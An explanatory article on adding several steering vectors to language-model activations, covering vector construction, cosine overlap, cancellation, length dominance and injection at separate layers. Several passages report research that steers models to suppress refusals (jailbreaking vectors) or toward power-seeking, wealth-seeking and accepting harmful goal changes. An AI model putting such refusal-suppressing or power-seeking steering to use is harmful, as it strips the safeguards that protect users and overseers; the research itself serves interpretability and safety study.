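# Composing multiple steering vectors and the interference between them

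## Steering vectors and what it means to combine them

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations during text generation to change one attribute of the output, such as its tone, length, language, or readiness to refuse a request. The model's weights don't change, and the steering ends when the vector is no longer added. Many practical uses call for more than one attribute, such as a reply that is both cautious and short, and the simplest way to get both is to add several vectors. Results so far are mixed. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov et al., 2026) lists some earlier studies that report destructive interference and others that report mild success, but none that isolates the cause.

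### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers that mix in information from the surrounding text. The numbers at any stage are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

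Nearly all current language models are transformers, and how their layers pass on results matters for steering. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described each layer as applying a linear map to the vector it receives, computing something from the result, and adding its output back to the vector. The running vector for a token, which they called the residual stream, is therefore the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

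Someone who adds a steering vector at layer 14 is thus doing what layer 14 does anyway. Every later layer receives the sum.

### Building one vector

The usual recipe is the difference in means. To get a vector for conciseness, Kang and colleagues took 540 prompts and made a second version of each by appending an instruction such as "Be concise." They ran both versions through the model and recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer, at the last token before the reply begins. Then they averaged the recordings in each group and subtracted:

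v = (mean activation with the attribute) − (mean activation without it)

Anything the two groups share, such as the chat formatting, cancels out, leaving everything that differs on average, whether or not the researcher wanted all of it. The conciseness pairs are a clean contrast, but the same team's contrast for jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests) compares 260 harmful instructions with 260 harmless ones, which also differ in subject matter. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) kept the questions fixed and varied the standing instructions. For an "expert" tone, they asked for authoritative academic prose in one run and a complete novice's voice in the other, then averaged the differences over up to 150 pairs.

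Kang and colleagues next rescaled each vector to length 1 and applied it:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, h' is the steered version, and α is the coefficient that sets the steering strength. Coefficients do not carry over between models. The team tried values from 1 to 8 on Meta's Llama models and from 10 to 80 on Alibaba's Qwen models because the two families' raw vectors differ greatly in length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) notes, citing earlier work, that very high values tend to degrade the text.

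For several attributes at one layer, the update becomes a sum:

h' = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … = h + Σ αᵢvᵢ

The alternative is to make one update per layer, adding each vector at the layer where it works best alone. Kang and colleagues' settings for Llama-3.1-8B use both forms. The language vector is added at layer 6 with a coefficient of 4, while the jailbreaking and conciseness vectors are both added at layer 14 with coefficients of 6. A three-way combination is therefore one update at layer 6 and a two-term sum at layer 14. Both forms are additive composition, which means the vectors are added with no further training. They are not equivalent, because by layer 14 the model has already put the language vector through eight layers of computation.

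### Overlap, in two dimensions

In an activation space with only two dimensions, the vector for "concise" might be v₁ = (1, 0) and the vector for "expert" v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. Because both vectors have length 1, it equals the sum of the products of their matching entries: 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, or orthogonal, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

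The projection of a movement onto a direction is how far the movement goes along that direction. Adding v₁ with a coefficient of 5 moves the activation 5 units toward "concise". If v₂ is also added with a coefficient of 5, the total movement is (5 − 3, 4) = (2, 4), and its projection onto "concise" is 2. The projection onto "expert" is also 2, because 2 × (−0.6) + 4 × 0.8 = 2. Cancellation has reduced the movement along each direction by three fifths, from 5 units to 2. With a cosine of +0.6, the vectors reinforce each other instead, and the movement along each direction is 8 units.

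In general, the movement along v₁ is α₁ + α₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors. The second term is zero when the vectors are orthogonal, which is why orthogonal vectors appeal to anyone who wants to set each strength separately.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the standard training objective does not determine the ordinary inner product, the multiply-and-add operation behind cosine similarity. At the final layer, a model's predictions depend only on products between the vector for the text and a vector for each candidate token. Stretching all the text vectors along one axis and shrinking the token vectors to match along the same axis changes the angles but not the predictions. The paper therefore describes it as surprising that ordinary cosine similarity sometimes tracks meaning reasonably well.

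### Why people expect vectors to add

The expectation that adding steering vectors will combine their effects comes from the linear representation hypothesis. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes this as the claim that neural networks encode information as a sum of "feature vectors", where a feature is any property the network represents. If a model already represents formal French as a quantity of French plus a quantity of formality, then adding a French vector and a formality vector should produce an activation similar to those the model normally produces.

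In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah distinguishes the claim that each feature occupies a single direction from the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The usual wording conflates the two, and Olah considers the second deeper. Linearity in this sense has two parts, "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling". Intensity as scaling is why it makes sense to multiply a steering vector by a coefficient. People rely on composition as addition when they sum steering vectors, and Olah notes that near-orthogonality between features is sufficient for it but not strictly necessary.

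The architecture supplies a second reason. Apart from a normalization step that rescales the residual stream, the first operation a layer applies to the stream is linear, so applying it to h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ gives the result for h plus a separate contribution from each vector. But that layer and every later one then apply nonlinear operations, so only tests on a model's outputs can show whether the effects still add.

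Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples; for instance, language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that a feature that fails the test was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose tying every claim to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, and asking separately whether a linear readout can find the feature and whether the model uses it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. The survey classifies much steering research as taking the hypothesis as a working assumption. Braun seems about right that the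 strong version is almost certainly false for transformers, but that enough features follow a direction over a useful range to make adding steering vectors worth trying. Whether a given pair of vectors will combine still has to be tested.

### Near-orthogonality by chance

Two random directions can easily lie close together in two dimensions, but they almost never do in 4,096, the width of the residual stream in some Llama models. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a short derivation. If we take two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions and rotate the coordinates so that the first lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical size of an entry is 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016,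 which puts the angle within about a degree of 90°.

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves that as the dimension d grows, the deviations from a right angle between random vectors, multiplied by roughly √d, approach a standard normal distribution. Large overlaps are therefore extremely rare by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, fewer than one random pair in a million would have a cosine beyond ±0.08, and a cosine of 0.3 is about nineteen times the typical chance value.

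Because there are so many nearly orthogonal directions, a network can also hold more features than it has dimensions. Researchers call this superposition, and *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) explains that it causes some interference between features.

Real activations are less spread out than random vectors. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that a single layer's contributions to Llama's residual stream cluster in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between the contributions of neighboring layers on different tokens had a standard deviation of 0.033, which is twice the value expected by chance and about what random vectors would have in 940 dimensions. Input token embeddings are even further from random. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found that in almost all the models examined,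 most of their pairwise cosines are positive, sometimes by a wide margin.

Steering vectors also overlap because attributes share meaning and contrast sets happen to share wording. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) built vectors that push a model to acknowledge a hint in the prompt, one for each of four kinds of hint. On Google's Gemma-3 12B, three of the four had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, compared with 0 ± 0.02 for random directions. High similarity is expected here because all the vectors target one behavior, but vectors for different attributes overlap too. Ghasemi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" in a small Llama model.

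A cosine between two steering vectors describes only the layer and model in which it was measured. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found that a concept's vectors at two adjacent layers had a cosine of only 0.88 to 0.90, and that the similarity decayed over ten or eleven layers. Vectors from randomly chosen texts drifted just as fast, so the drift comes from the residual stream and is unrelated to the concept.

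A cosine near zero means that two vectors will not cancel directly, but it is poor evidence that the model represents the attributes independently. Earlier work had taken orthogonality between concept vectors as a sign that the model represents the concepts separately. Lee and colleagues note that this argument weakened once others observed that random concepts are nearly orthogonal too.

### Scoring several attributes at once

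Suppose a judge scores two attributes from 0 to 1, and one combination of vectors gets 0.9 and 0.1 while another gets 0.5 and 0.5. Both average 0.5, though the first has nearly lost one attribute. Kang and colleagues therefore use the harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, which gives 0.18 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. They also include a score for relevance and coherence, so that a model cannot do well by producing short German text that is irrelevant or incoherent. However, they average each score over all the responses before taking the harmonic mean, so a model that answered half the prompts in full-length German and the other half in very terse English would still get a decent score, even though no single response showed both attributes.

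Ghasemi and colleagues score the change from the unsteered model instead. Their "geometric gain" is the Kth root of the product of the absolute changes in K attributes, with a positive sign if every attribute improved and a negative sign otherwise. On a 10-point scale, changes of +4 and −1 average +1.5, but the gain is −√(4 × 1) = −2. Changes of +1 and +1 have a lower average but a gain of +1. The size of a negative gain means little. Changes of +1 and −1 give a gain of −1, which is better than the −2 for +4 and −1, even though one attribute fell by the same amount in both cases.

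The ranking of steering methods can depend on the measure used. When Ghasemi and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B toward three conversational tones at once, plain addition reached a mean score of 5.74 and their own method, which rotates the activation instead of adding to it, reached 5.65. The unsteered model scored 5.16. Rotation did better on geometric gain, at +0.24 against −0.07 for addition. On a third measure, the share of targeted attributes that improved in each response, addition and rotation were nearly equal, at 40% and 39%. An attribute can also get worse even when the average gain is positive. With three tones on a smaller Llama model, rotation averaged a gain of +0.02, but its weakest attribute scored slightly below the unsteered level.

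A poor joint score can also have several causes. One is geometric overlap between the vectors, which their cosine similarity measures before the model generates any text. Another is that their effects don't add. Testing this takes four measurements of the output: one without steering, one with each vector alone, and one with both. Overlapping vectors can interfere even when their effects add. If the model in the two-dimensional example responded in strict proportion to movement, the "concise" vector alone would contribute 5 units of conciseness, the "expert" vector alone −3, and the pair 2, so most of the conciseness would be lost even though the effects add exactly. Orthogonal vectors can have effects that don't add if a later layer responds to them jointly. The attributes themselves may also conflict, regardless of the vectors. Toxic text usually has negative sentiment, as Braun observes,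 so a vector that raised toxicity without changing sentiment would go against the way people write.

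## How vectors added at one layer cancel or overpower each other

The interference from geometric overlap depends on the cosine similarity c between the two steering vectors. If both vectors have length 1, adding them at the same layer with a coefficient of 1 gives a push of 1 + c along each vector, as in the two-dimensional example. This push is the projection of the total movement onto that vector. The squared length of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2c, so the activation moves a distance of √(2 + 2c).

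At layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, Ghasemi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.45 between the "concise" and "expert" vectors and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". The table gives calculations for both cases and, between them, for orthogonal vectors.

| Cosine | Push along each vector | Length of the sum | Coefficient that restores a push of 1 | Length at that coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
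| −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.46 | 1.46 | 1.71 | 0.68 | 1.17 |

The sum of "concise" and "expert" is about as long as either vector alone, but the push in each direction falls by almost half. Raising both coefficients to 1.82 restores the pushes, but makes the total movement a third longer than orthogonal vectors would need. "Casual" and "empathetic" instead reinforce each other, so a researcher who tuned the two vectors separately gets 46% more of both than intended.

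The overlap between two vectors is usually positive when their traits are similar in meaning and negative when they are opposed. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), vectors for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction) tended to have positive cosines with one another and negative cosines with the vectors for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The pattern was strongest on Google's Gemma and weakest on Qwen. Vectors also overlap for some traits that psychologists treat as separate, such as agreeableness and openness in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025).

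Even vectors for opposite traits don't cancel completely. Ghasemi and colleagues' vectors for honesty and dishonesty had an average cosine of about −0.52 across the model. At that cosine, adding the two at a strength of one unit each would still move the activation 0.98 units, almost as far as either one alone. The remaining movement reflects whatever the two contrasts have in common, which cannot be honesty.

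### Three or more vectors

For a larger set of unit vectors d₁, d₂, … with coefficients α₁, α₂, …, the pairwise cosines go into a table called the Gram matrix, G, whose entry Gⱼₖ is the inner product of dⱼ and dₖ. The diagonal entries are 1. The push along dⱼ is then

αⱼ + Σ Gⱼₖαₖ, summed over every other vector k,

or (Gα)ⱼ in matrix notation, and the squared length of the whole movement is αᵀGα.

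Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, published full matrices for four values that an answer about climate policy might emphasize. They built each vector as a difference in means between prompts that gave the model a persona holding the value and neutral prompts. These are the cosines at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, with a last column that adds up each row:

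| | Accuracy | Technology and economics | Social justice | Future ethics | Push if all four coefficients are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 2.71 |
| Technology and economics | 0.62 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 3.15 |
| Social justice | 0.54 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.87 | 3.18 |
| Future ethics | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 1 | 3.18 |

Adding only the social justice vector moves the activation 87% as far along the future ethics direction as adding the future ethics vector itself. Adding all four vectors moves the activation 3.5 units, compared with 2 units if they were orthogonal. Pan and colleagues attribute most of the overlap to a general shift from neutral to opinionated text, which every persona produces.

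The overlap depends on how the vectors are made as well as on which values they represent. When the same team trained classifiers to detect which values a question involves and used the classifiers' weights as directions, every pair had a cosine between −0.21 and +0.21. A third method used principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of activations varies most. With this method, the cosine between social justice and future ethics was −0.66 on the 3B model and +0.75 on the 8B model. The 3B model's social justice vector may have come out backward, since the analysis doesn't determine which end of the axis is positive. Steering with that vector did slightly lower the emphasis on social justice. If so, flipping the vector's sign would remove the cancellation.

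The largest overlap between any two vectors in the set, ignoring sign, gives a worst-case bound. *C²U in RAG* (2026), which concerns suppressing several concepts at once in systems that retrieve documents, calls this number μ. When K unit vectors are added with coefficients of 1, the push along each vector is at least 1 − (K − 1)μ. If μ is 0.45, each push is at least 0.55 with two vectors and 0.10 with three, but with four the bound no longer guarantees that every push is positive. If μ is 0.08, which overlaps between random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost never exceed, every push is guaranteed to be positive with up to 13 vectors. The pushes in real sets are usually larger than the bound, because it assumes that every other vector opposes the first as strongly as μ allows.

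Multiplying every coefficient by the same number doesn't help with overlap, because it scales the wanted and unwanted pushes equally and leaves their ratio unchanged. The effects on the model's output don't have to keep that ratio, however. Pan and colleagues steered toward one value at a time and raised the coefficient from 15 to 45. A judge saw more emphasis on the target value than in the unsteered response in 62.5% of comparisons at the lower setting and 74.4% at the higher one, while the share for the other values stayed near 63%. With only 20 questions per setting, the figures are noisy, but they don't show the two shares rising in proportion.

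### When one vector is longer

Raw difference-in-means vectors differ in length, and the longer one can overpower the shorter. If the first vector has length 1, the second has length L, and the cosine between them is c, adding both pushes the activation by 1 + Lc along the first. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest of their personality-trait vectors on Llama-3.2-3B was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, but only 1.4 times as long at layer 14 and 1.6 times at layer 21. With lengths of 2.8 and 1 and a cosine of −0.45, the push along the shorter vector is 1 − 1.26 = −0.26, so the activation ends up farther from that attribute than it would with no steering. The push along the longer vector falls only from 2.8 to 2.35.

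That calculation is an illustration, because its two numbers come from different sets of attributes. The length ratio comes from traits such as deception and humor, while the cosine comes from conversational tones, whose vectors were more even in length. At a cosine of −0.45, the longer vector reverses the shorter one's push only if it is more than 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times as long. The ratios at layers 14 and 21 would leave the shorter vector with pushes of 0.37 and 0.28, weak but in the right direction.

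When two vectors are orthogonal, adding the longer one doesn't reduce how far the shorter one moves the activations in its own direction. But if both share one coefficient, the longer vector limits how far the shorter one can be scaled up. Suppose the text stays coherent as long as the total movement is at most 2.8 units. Alone, the shorter vector could account for all 2.8. Added to a vector 2.8 times as long, with the same coefficient for both, it can contribute at most 0.94 units.

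Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes this kind of dominance. It also rules out reversal for two vectors with equal coefficients, since 1 + c is never negative. Reversal is still possible with three vectors. For example, if one has a cosine of −0.6 with each of the other two, its push is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Changing one coefficient also changes the push along every direction its vector overlaps with. Pan and colleagues solve for the coefficients that give each direction exactly the requested push, which is one of several ways to remove overlap. Vectors of equal length can still affect the text by different amounts, and Ghasemi and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance how hard each attribute needs pushing.

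Their results for plain addition show the combined effect of these problems. For each combination, they chose the largest coefficient that kept the text coherent. On Llama-3.2-3B, addition raised tone scores by 1.95 points out of 10 when they steered one tone, 0.66 for two and 0.27 for three. For personality traits, the gains were 1.26, 0.74 and 0.41. The steeper decline for tones is consistent with cancellation, since the trait vectors mostly have small cosines, but the decline for traits needs another explanation. The comparison is rough because unsteered tone scores also rose, from 3.80 to 5.22, as the number of tones increased, even though each tone appeared equally often. The judge's scores therefore seem to depend partly on how many attributes it rates.

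### Total length

A sum of steering vectors can also fail because it is too long. Adding K orthogonal unit vectors moves the activation √K units, and positive cosines between the vectors move it further. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured a length of 1.724, almost exactly √3, for the sum of three nearly orthogonal directions on a Gemma model. On a Qwen model, where the three directions had cosines of up to 0.24 with each other, the length was 1.91.

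How far steering can safely move an activation depends on the activation's length. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model that reads images toward fear when it assesses hazards, gives average activation lengths of about 244 to 391 at three late layers, against 33 to 59 for the difference vectors. An unscaled difference vector is thus about a seventh as long as the activation. The paper rejects scaling vectors to the activation's full length, on the grounds that this would take the model far outside the range it saw in training and make the text degenerate. Pan and colleagues likewise set their coefficients so that one vector moves the activation by about 15% of its length. Adding all four of their value vectors at that strength would move it by about 52%.

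When Ghasemi and colleagues added pairs of trait vectors on Qwen-2.5-7B, coherence fell sharply as the multiplier increased. On a scale of 0 to 100, it was 90.1 at a multiplier of 0.5, 45.8 at 1 and 6.0 at 2. The trait scores never rose more than 0.03 above their unsteered level of 2.13, so no setting in this range gave useful steering. Because the tests used only pairs, they don't show how much of the damage came from adding a second vector. The team's own rotation method avoids this damage by keeping the activation's length unchanged.

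Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether the damage from adding several vectors comes from their combined length or from their directions. They took the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, which researchers then try to label. On Gemma-2-2B, adding three directions with a coefficient of 200 each made 58.3% of responses to everyday requests degenerate. For example, a request for a soup recipe produced "Simple and Delicious Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup". One of the directions alone, at the same coefficient, spoiled no responses. The greater combined length doesn't explain most of the damage, because random directions scaled to the same total length, 345, spoiled only 1.7% of responses.

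A second control, on Qwen3-1.7B, compared the original three directions with five other sets of three that had the same total length and were also nearly orthogonal. The other sets made between 8.3% and 54.2% of responses degenerate, against 4.2% for the original set. The original set also filled about a tenth of its responses with placeholder codes, which the others never did. Total length is therefore a poor predictor of how much text a sum will ruin, since much depends on which directions go into it.

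### Overlap at different depths

Ghasemi and colleagues found that both the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them change from layer to layer. Different traits had the longest vector at different layers, and some pairs of tone vectors were aligned at one layer and opposed at another. They conclude that the choice of layer only determines which pattern of interference applies. Pan and colleagues found much more stability. The Gram matrices of their value vectors at different layers, or at least at neighboring ones, differed by less than 0.08 in Frobenius norm, so no single cosine changed by more than about 0.06. The difference between the two results may arise because all four value vectors share a large component, while the tone vectors do not.

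Two steering vectors can keep a stable cosine with each other across layers even as both change direction, because they rotate together. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), most steering directions had a cosine of only about 0.5 with their own counterparts two layers away, and at eight layers the similarity was near that of random vectors. Researchers therefore need to compute the cosine between two vectors at each layer and then average the cosines. Averaging each vector over many layers first would combine nearly orthogonal directions and destroy the relationship between the two vectors.

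### A theorem on adding two persona vectors

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, state conditions under which two personality traits can both come through. They add the first trait's vector with a coefficient of 1 and the second's with a coefficient of λ:

h' = h + v₁ + λv₂

A trait's loss is 1 minus its average judged score on a scale of 0 to 1. The theorem assumes that each vector, added alone, brings its own trait's loss close to zero. If the cosine c is zero or positive, both losses stay small once λ reaches 1 − c plus a small margin for error. Orthogonal traits need a λ of about 1, and traits with a cosine of 0.46 need about 0.54. If c is negative, then by the theorem no value of λ keeps both losses small.

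The threshold follows from the overlap between the vectors. If two vectors of length 1 have cosine similarity c and the second is scaled by λ, the push along the first is 1 + λc and the push along the second is λ + c. When c is positive, the second push reaches 1 at λ = 1 − c and the first never drops below 1. When c is −0.45, the second push needs λ = 1.45 to reach 1, which cuts the first to 0.35. Under a companion theorem, a negative λ can suppress the second trait while preserving the first if the two are orthogonal or opposed. At c = −0.45 and λ = −1, for example, the first push grows to 1.45.

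The result for opposed traits is weaker than it looks. It holds the first coefficient at 1, but raising both coefficients to 1/(1 + c) gives both vectors a full push, as in the first table, provided the model tolerates the longer movement. The stated assumptions also don't seem to imply the result, since they require only that a trait's loss never rises as the trait gets stronger. If a push of 0.8 already gives a nearly perfect score, then with c = −0.1 and λ = 1, both pushes are 0.9 and both losses are small. It is safer to treat opposition as interference that grows with the angle than as a barrier at 90°. Ghasemi and colleagues did raise both traits with their rotation method, though only from 5.75 to 6.38 for "concise" and from 7.50 to 7.69 for "expert".

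The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first, local linearity, is that for movements within a certain radius, each trait's internal score changes in proportion to the push along its vector, with an error no larger than some multiple of the movement's squared length. The second is that when a model's weights have changed to express a trait, the resulting shift in activations lies mostly along the trait's vector and is proportional to how far the activation already extended that way. The second assumption fits additive steering poorly, because a steering vector with a fixed coefficient adds the same amount to every activation.

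Local linearity is doubtful at the strengths people use. Pan and colleagues report that a linear approximation of steering's effect on judged emphasis holds only for movements below 1% of the activation's length, while useful steering takes about 15%. Going from 1% to 15% multiplies the linear term by 15 and the permitted error by 225. Their result doesn't refute the assumption, which applies to an internal score and allows the judged score to depend nonlinearly on that internal score. But Ma and colleagues don't test the assumption on sums, since their experiments measure a model's personality without ever adding two trait vectors, and they acknowledge that the effects of traits may be nonlinear.

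## Injecting vectors at one layer or at separate layers

Vectors added at the same layer interfere wherever they overlap, so several teams have injected each vector at its own layer, often with better results. However, most of them also changed the vectors' strengths, so it is hard to tell how much the separation itself helped.

### How the first vector changes before the second arrives

Vectors at a shared layer enter the model as one sum, whereas a vector added earlier passes through part of the model before the next one joins it. Suppose a researcher adds v₁ at layer 10 and v₂ at layer 14, and let F stand for everything that the layers in between do to the residual stream. By layer 14, the first vector has changed the activation by

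δ = F(h + α₁v₁) − F(h)

The researcher then adds α₂v₂. If v₂ has length 1, the total push along it is

α₂ + δ · v₂

where the dot is the inner product. If two unit vectors shared a layer, the second term would be α₁ times the cosine between them. At separate layers, that cosine no longer settles the matter. The overlap that counts is between v₂ and δ, which is the first vector as the intervening layers have transformed it.

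Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, δ consists of α₁v₁ plus the resulting change in the intervening layers' outputs. If those layers barely respond to the first vector, separating the injections changes little. If they do respond, they can either remove interference or create it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), with coefficients of 5, cut each other's push to 2 at a shared layer. Suppose the layers in between respond to the first vector by adding (−1, 3). Then δ is (4, 3), which is orthogonal to v₂, so v₂ keeps its full push of 5. If v₂ is instead (0, 1), it is orthogonal to v₁ and the two would not interfere at a shared layer. But if the layers in between respond by adding (0, −3), δ is (5, −3) and the push along v₂ drops to 2.

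Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, measured δ in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained one vector for each layer to make the models better at mathematics, then tracked how each vector changed the activations at later layers. One layer later, the change pointed in nearly the same direction for every token, with a cosine of at least 0.8 to the average change. The cosine fell at more distant layers but stayed above 0.3. The change was also nearly orthogonal to the vectors trained for the later layers, even though all the vectors were trained for the same goal.

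If the same is true of vectors with different goals, injecting them several layers apart should make opposed vectors cancel less and aligned vectors reinforce each other less. Their effects on the output could still interfere. By the final layer of the Qwen model, the average changes from any two injection layers had a cosine of at least 0.75, unless one of the two was the last layer itself. Vectors can thus be nearly orthogonal where a researcher adds them and still push the output in the same direction. Presumably they can also push it in opposite directions.

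The second vector, v₂, may also no longer be the right direction. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, point out that researchers usually derive v₂ from unsteered activations and then add it to activations that the first vector has already shifted. They report that chaining independently trained personality vectors made Llama-3-8B incoherent before any trait had moved much. Their main multi-trait comparison omits this baseline, so it doesn't show whether weaker settings would have worked.

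For difference-in-means vectors, the mismatch may be smaller than it sounds. Recomputing v₂ with the first vector switched on would give

v₂ + (mean δ with the second attribute) − (mean δ without it)

The last two terms cancel if the first vector shifts both groups equally, so v₂ changes only if the shift depends on whether the text shows the second attribute. The measurements by Sinii and colleagues show that δ varies between tokens, but not whether it varies with a second attribute. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes a precaution from earlier work on steering one attribute at successive layers. The method, Mean Activation Transport, estimates each layer's vector with the interventions at earlier layers already in place.

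### Five behaviors in Llama 2

The comparison between one layer and several goes back to *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* by van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024). They steered Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat toward and away from five behaviors: myopia (preferring a reward now to a better one later), wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy (giving users the answer that suits their politics). Each test question had two possible answers. One question offered a choice between an 8% chance of $100 today and a 12% chance of $200 in a month. The score was the share of answers that matched the behavior.

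The team first tried each vector alone at eight layers and fourteen strengths. Layers 10 and 15 worked best. At layer 15, four of the behaviors could be increased or decreased, but sycophancy hardly changed, so it can't be used to measure the effect of combining vectors.

They then merged all five vectors into one and injected it at layer 15, repeating the test at layer 10. They tried eight versions, using either the individually tuned coefficients or a coefficient of 1 for each vector, taking either the sum or the mean, and either adding or subtracting the result. At layer 15, only myopia moved substantially in the intended direction, though subtracting the sum with tuned coefficients made the model more myopic than it was without steering. No version had much effect on wealth-seeking. For opposition to immigration, adding the merged vector generally lowered the score and subtracting it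 raised the score, the reverse of what the team intended. Some versions made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

To inject at separate layers, the team added the myopia vector at layer 11, wealth-seeking at 12, sycophancy at 13, agreeableness at 14 and opposition to immigration at 15. They multiplied all five by one global coefficient, which they varied from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.05. Myopia and wealth-seeking shifted about as much as when each vector was used alone. Opposition to immigration responded only to small coefficients, which moved agreeableness in the wrong direction. At global coefficients of −1 and 1, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points.

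Van der Weij and colleagues concluded that interactions between steering at different layers do less harm than merging the vectors into one direction. They had expected steering at one layer to disrupt steering at the next.

The comparison gave separate layers an advantage by testing them at 81 global coefficients, while the merged vector had only eight versions, four in each direction. Those versions also tended toward extremes of strength. The tuned sum applied each of the five vectors at the strength the search had picked as most effective for that vector alone, so the total could easily be too strong. The tuned mean gave each vector a fifth of that strength. Only the untuned sum and mean have exact counterparts in the sweep of separate layers, at global coefficients of ±1 and ±0.2. The paper acknowledges that other settings might make merging work.

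Still, strength alone probably doesn't explain all of the results. Scaling a merged vector doesn't change the sign of its push along a direction, so testing more strengths might not have fixed the reversed effect on opposition to immigration. The separate-layer results also show clear interference. The vector for opposition to immigration had worked alone at layer 15 but became unreliable there in the combination, so a poor choice of layer can't be the reason. The likely cause is the four vectors added at earlier layers.

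### Pairs that worked at one layer

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* that vectors can be combined at the same layer of Llama 2 7B Chat. They trained each vector to make responses showing a behavior more likely and responses showing its opposite less likely, rather than computing it by subtracting average activations. They then added pairs of these vectors at layer 15 and had GPT-4 score open-ended answers from 1 to 4.

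| Behavior | Unsteered | Its own vector | Both vectors in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.67 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| Accepting harmful changes to its goals | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| Hallucination | 1.37 | 2.64 | 3.24 |

The first two rows show one pair of vectors, and the last two show another. All four behaviors were stronger with both vectors than with the first alone, so neither pair canceled, but this reinforcement is also a form of interference. It is expected for power and wealth, which are close in meaning. The second pair looks less related, but both of its vectors may make the model more likely to accept any proposal in the question.

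The pairs also steer harder in total than either vector alone, because both vectors keep a coefficient of 1. A fairer check on whether the second vector contributes anything specific would compare the pair with the first vector alone, with its coefficient raised until the total movement is the same. The results do show that addition at layer 15 of this model can work. They don't show that van der Weij and colleagues could have merged their five vectors successfully, because the number of vectors, how they were made and the form of the test all differ.

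### Each vector at its best layer

Kang and colleagues ran the broadest test of separate layers, on two Llama and two Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They combined a vector for the output language with one that suppresses refusals, one for conciseness, or both. For each model, they chose the layers and strengths by testing each vector alone at four depths. The language vector worked best at the earliest depth, and the other two generally worked best at the second. At the deepest, the language vector failed almost completely in every model.

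The team compared each combination with a prompt that asked for the same attributes. For language plus refusal suppression, steering scored higher than prompting on average in all four models, with the largest margin in Llama-3.1-70B. For language plus conciseness, steering generally scored lower than prompting. With all three attributes, steering scored higher in every model, although the results varied more between languages than for either pair.

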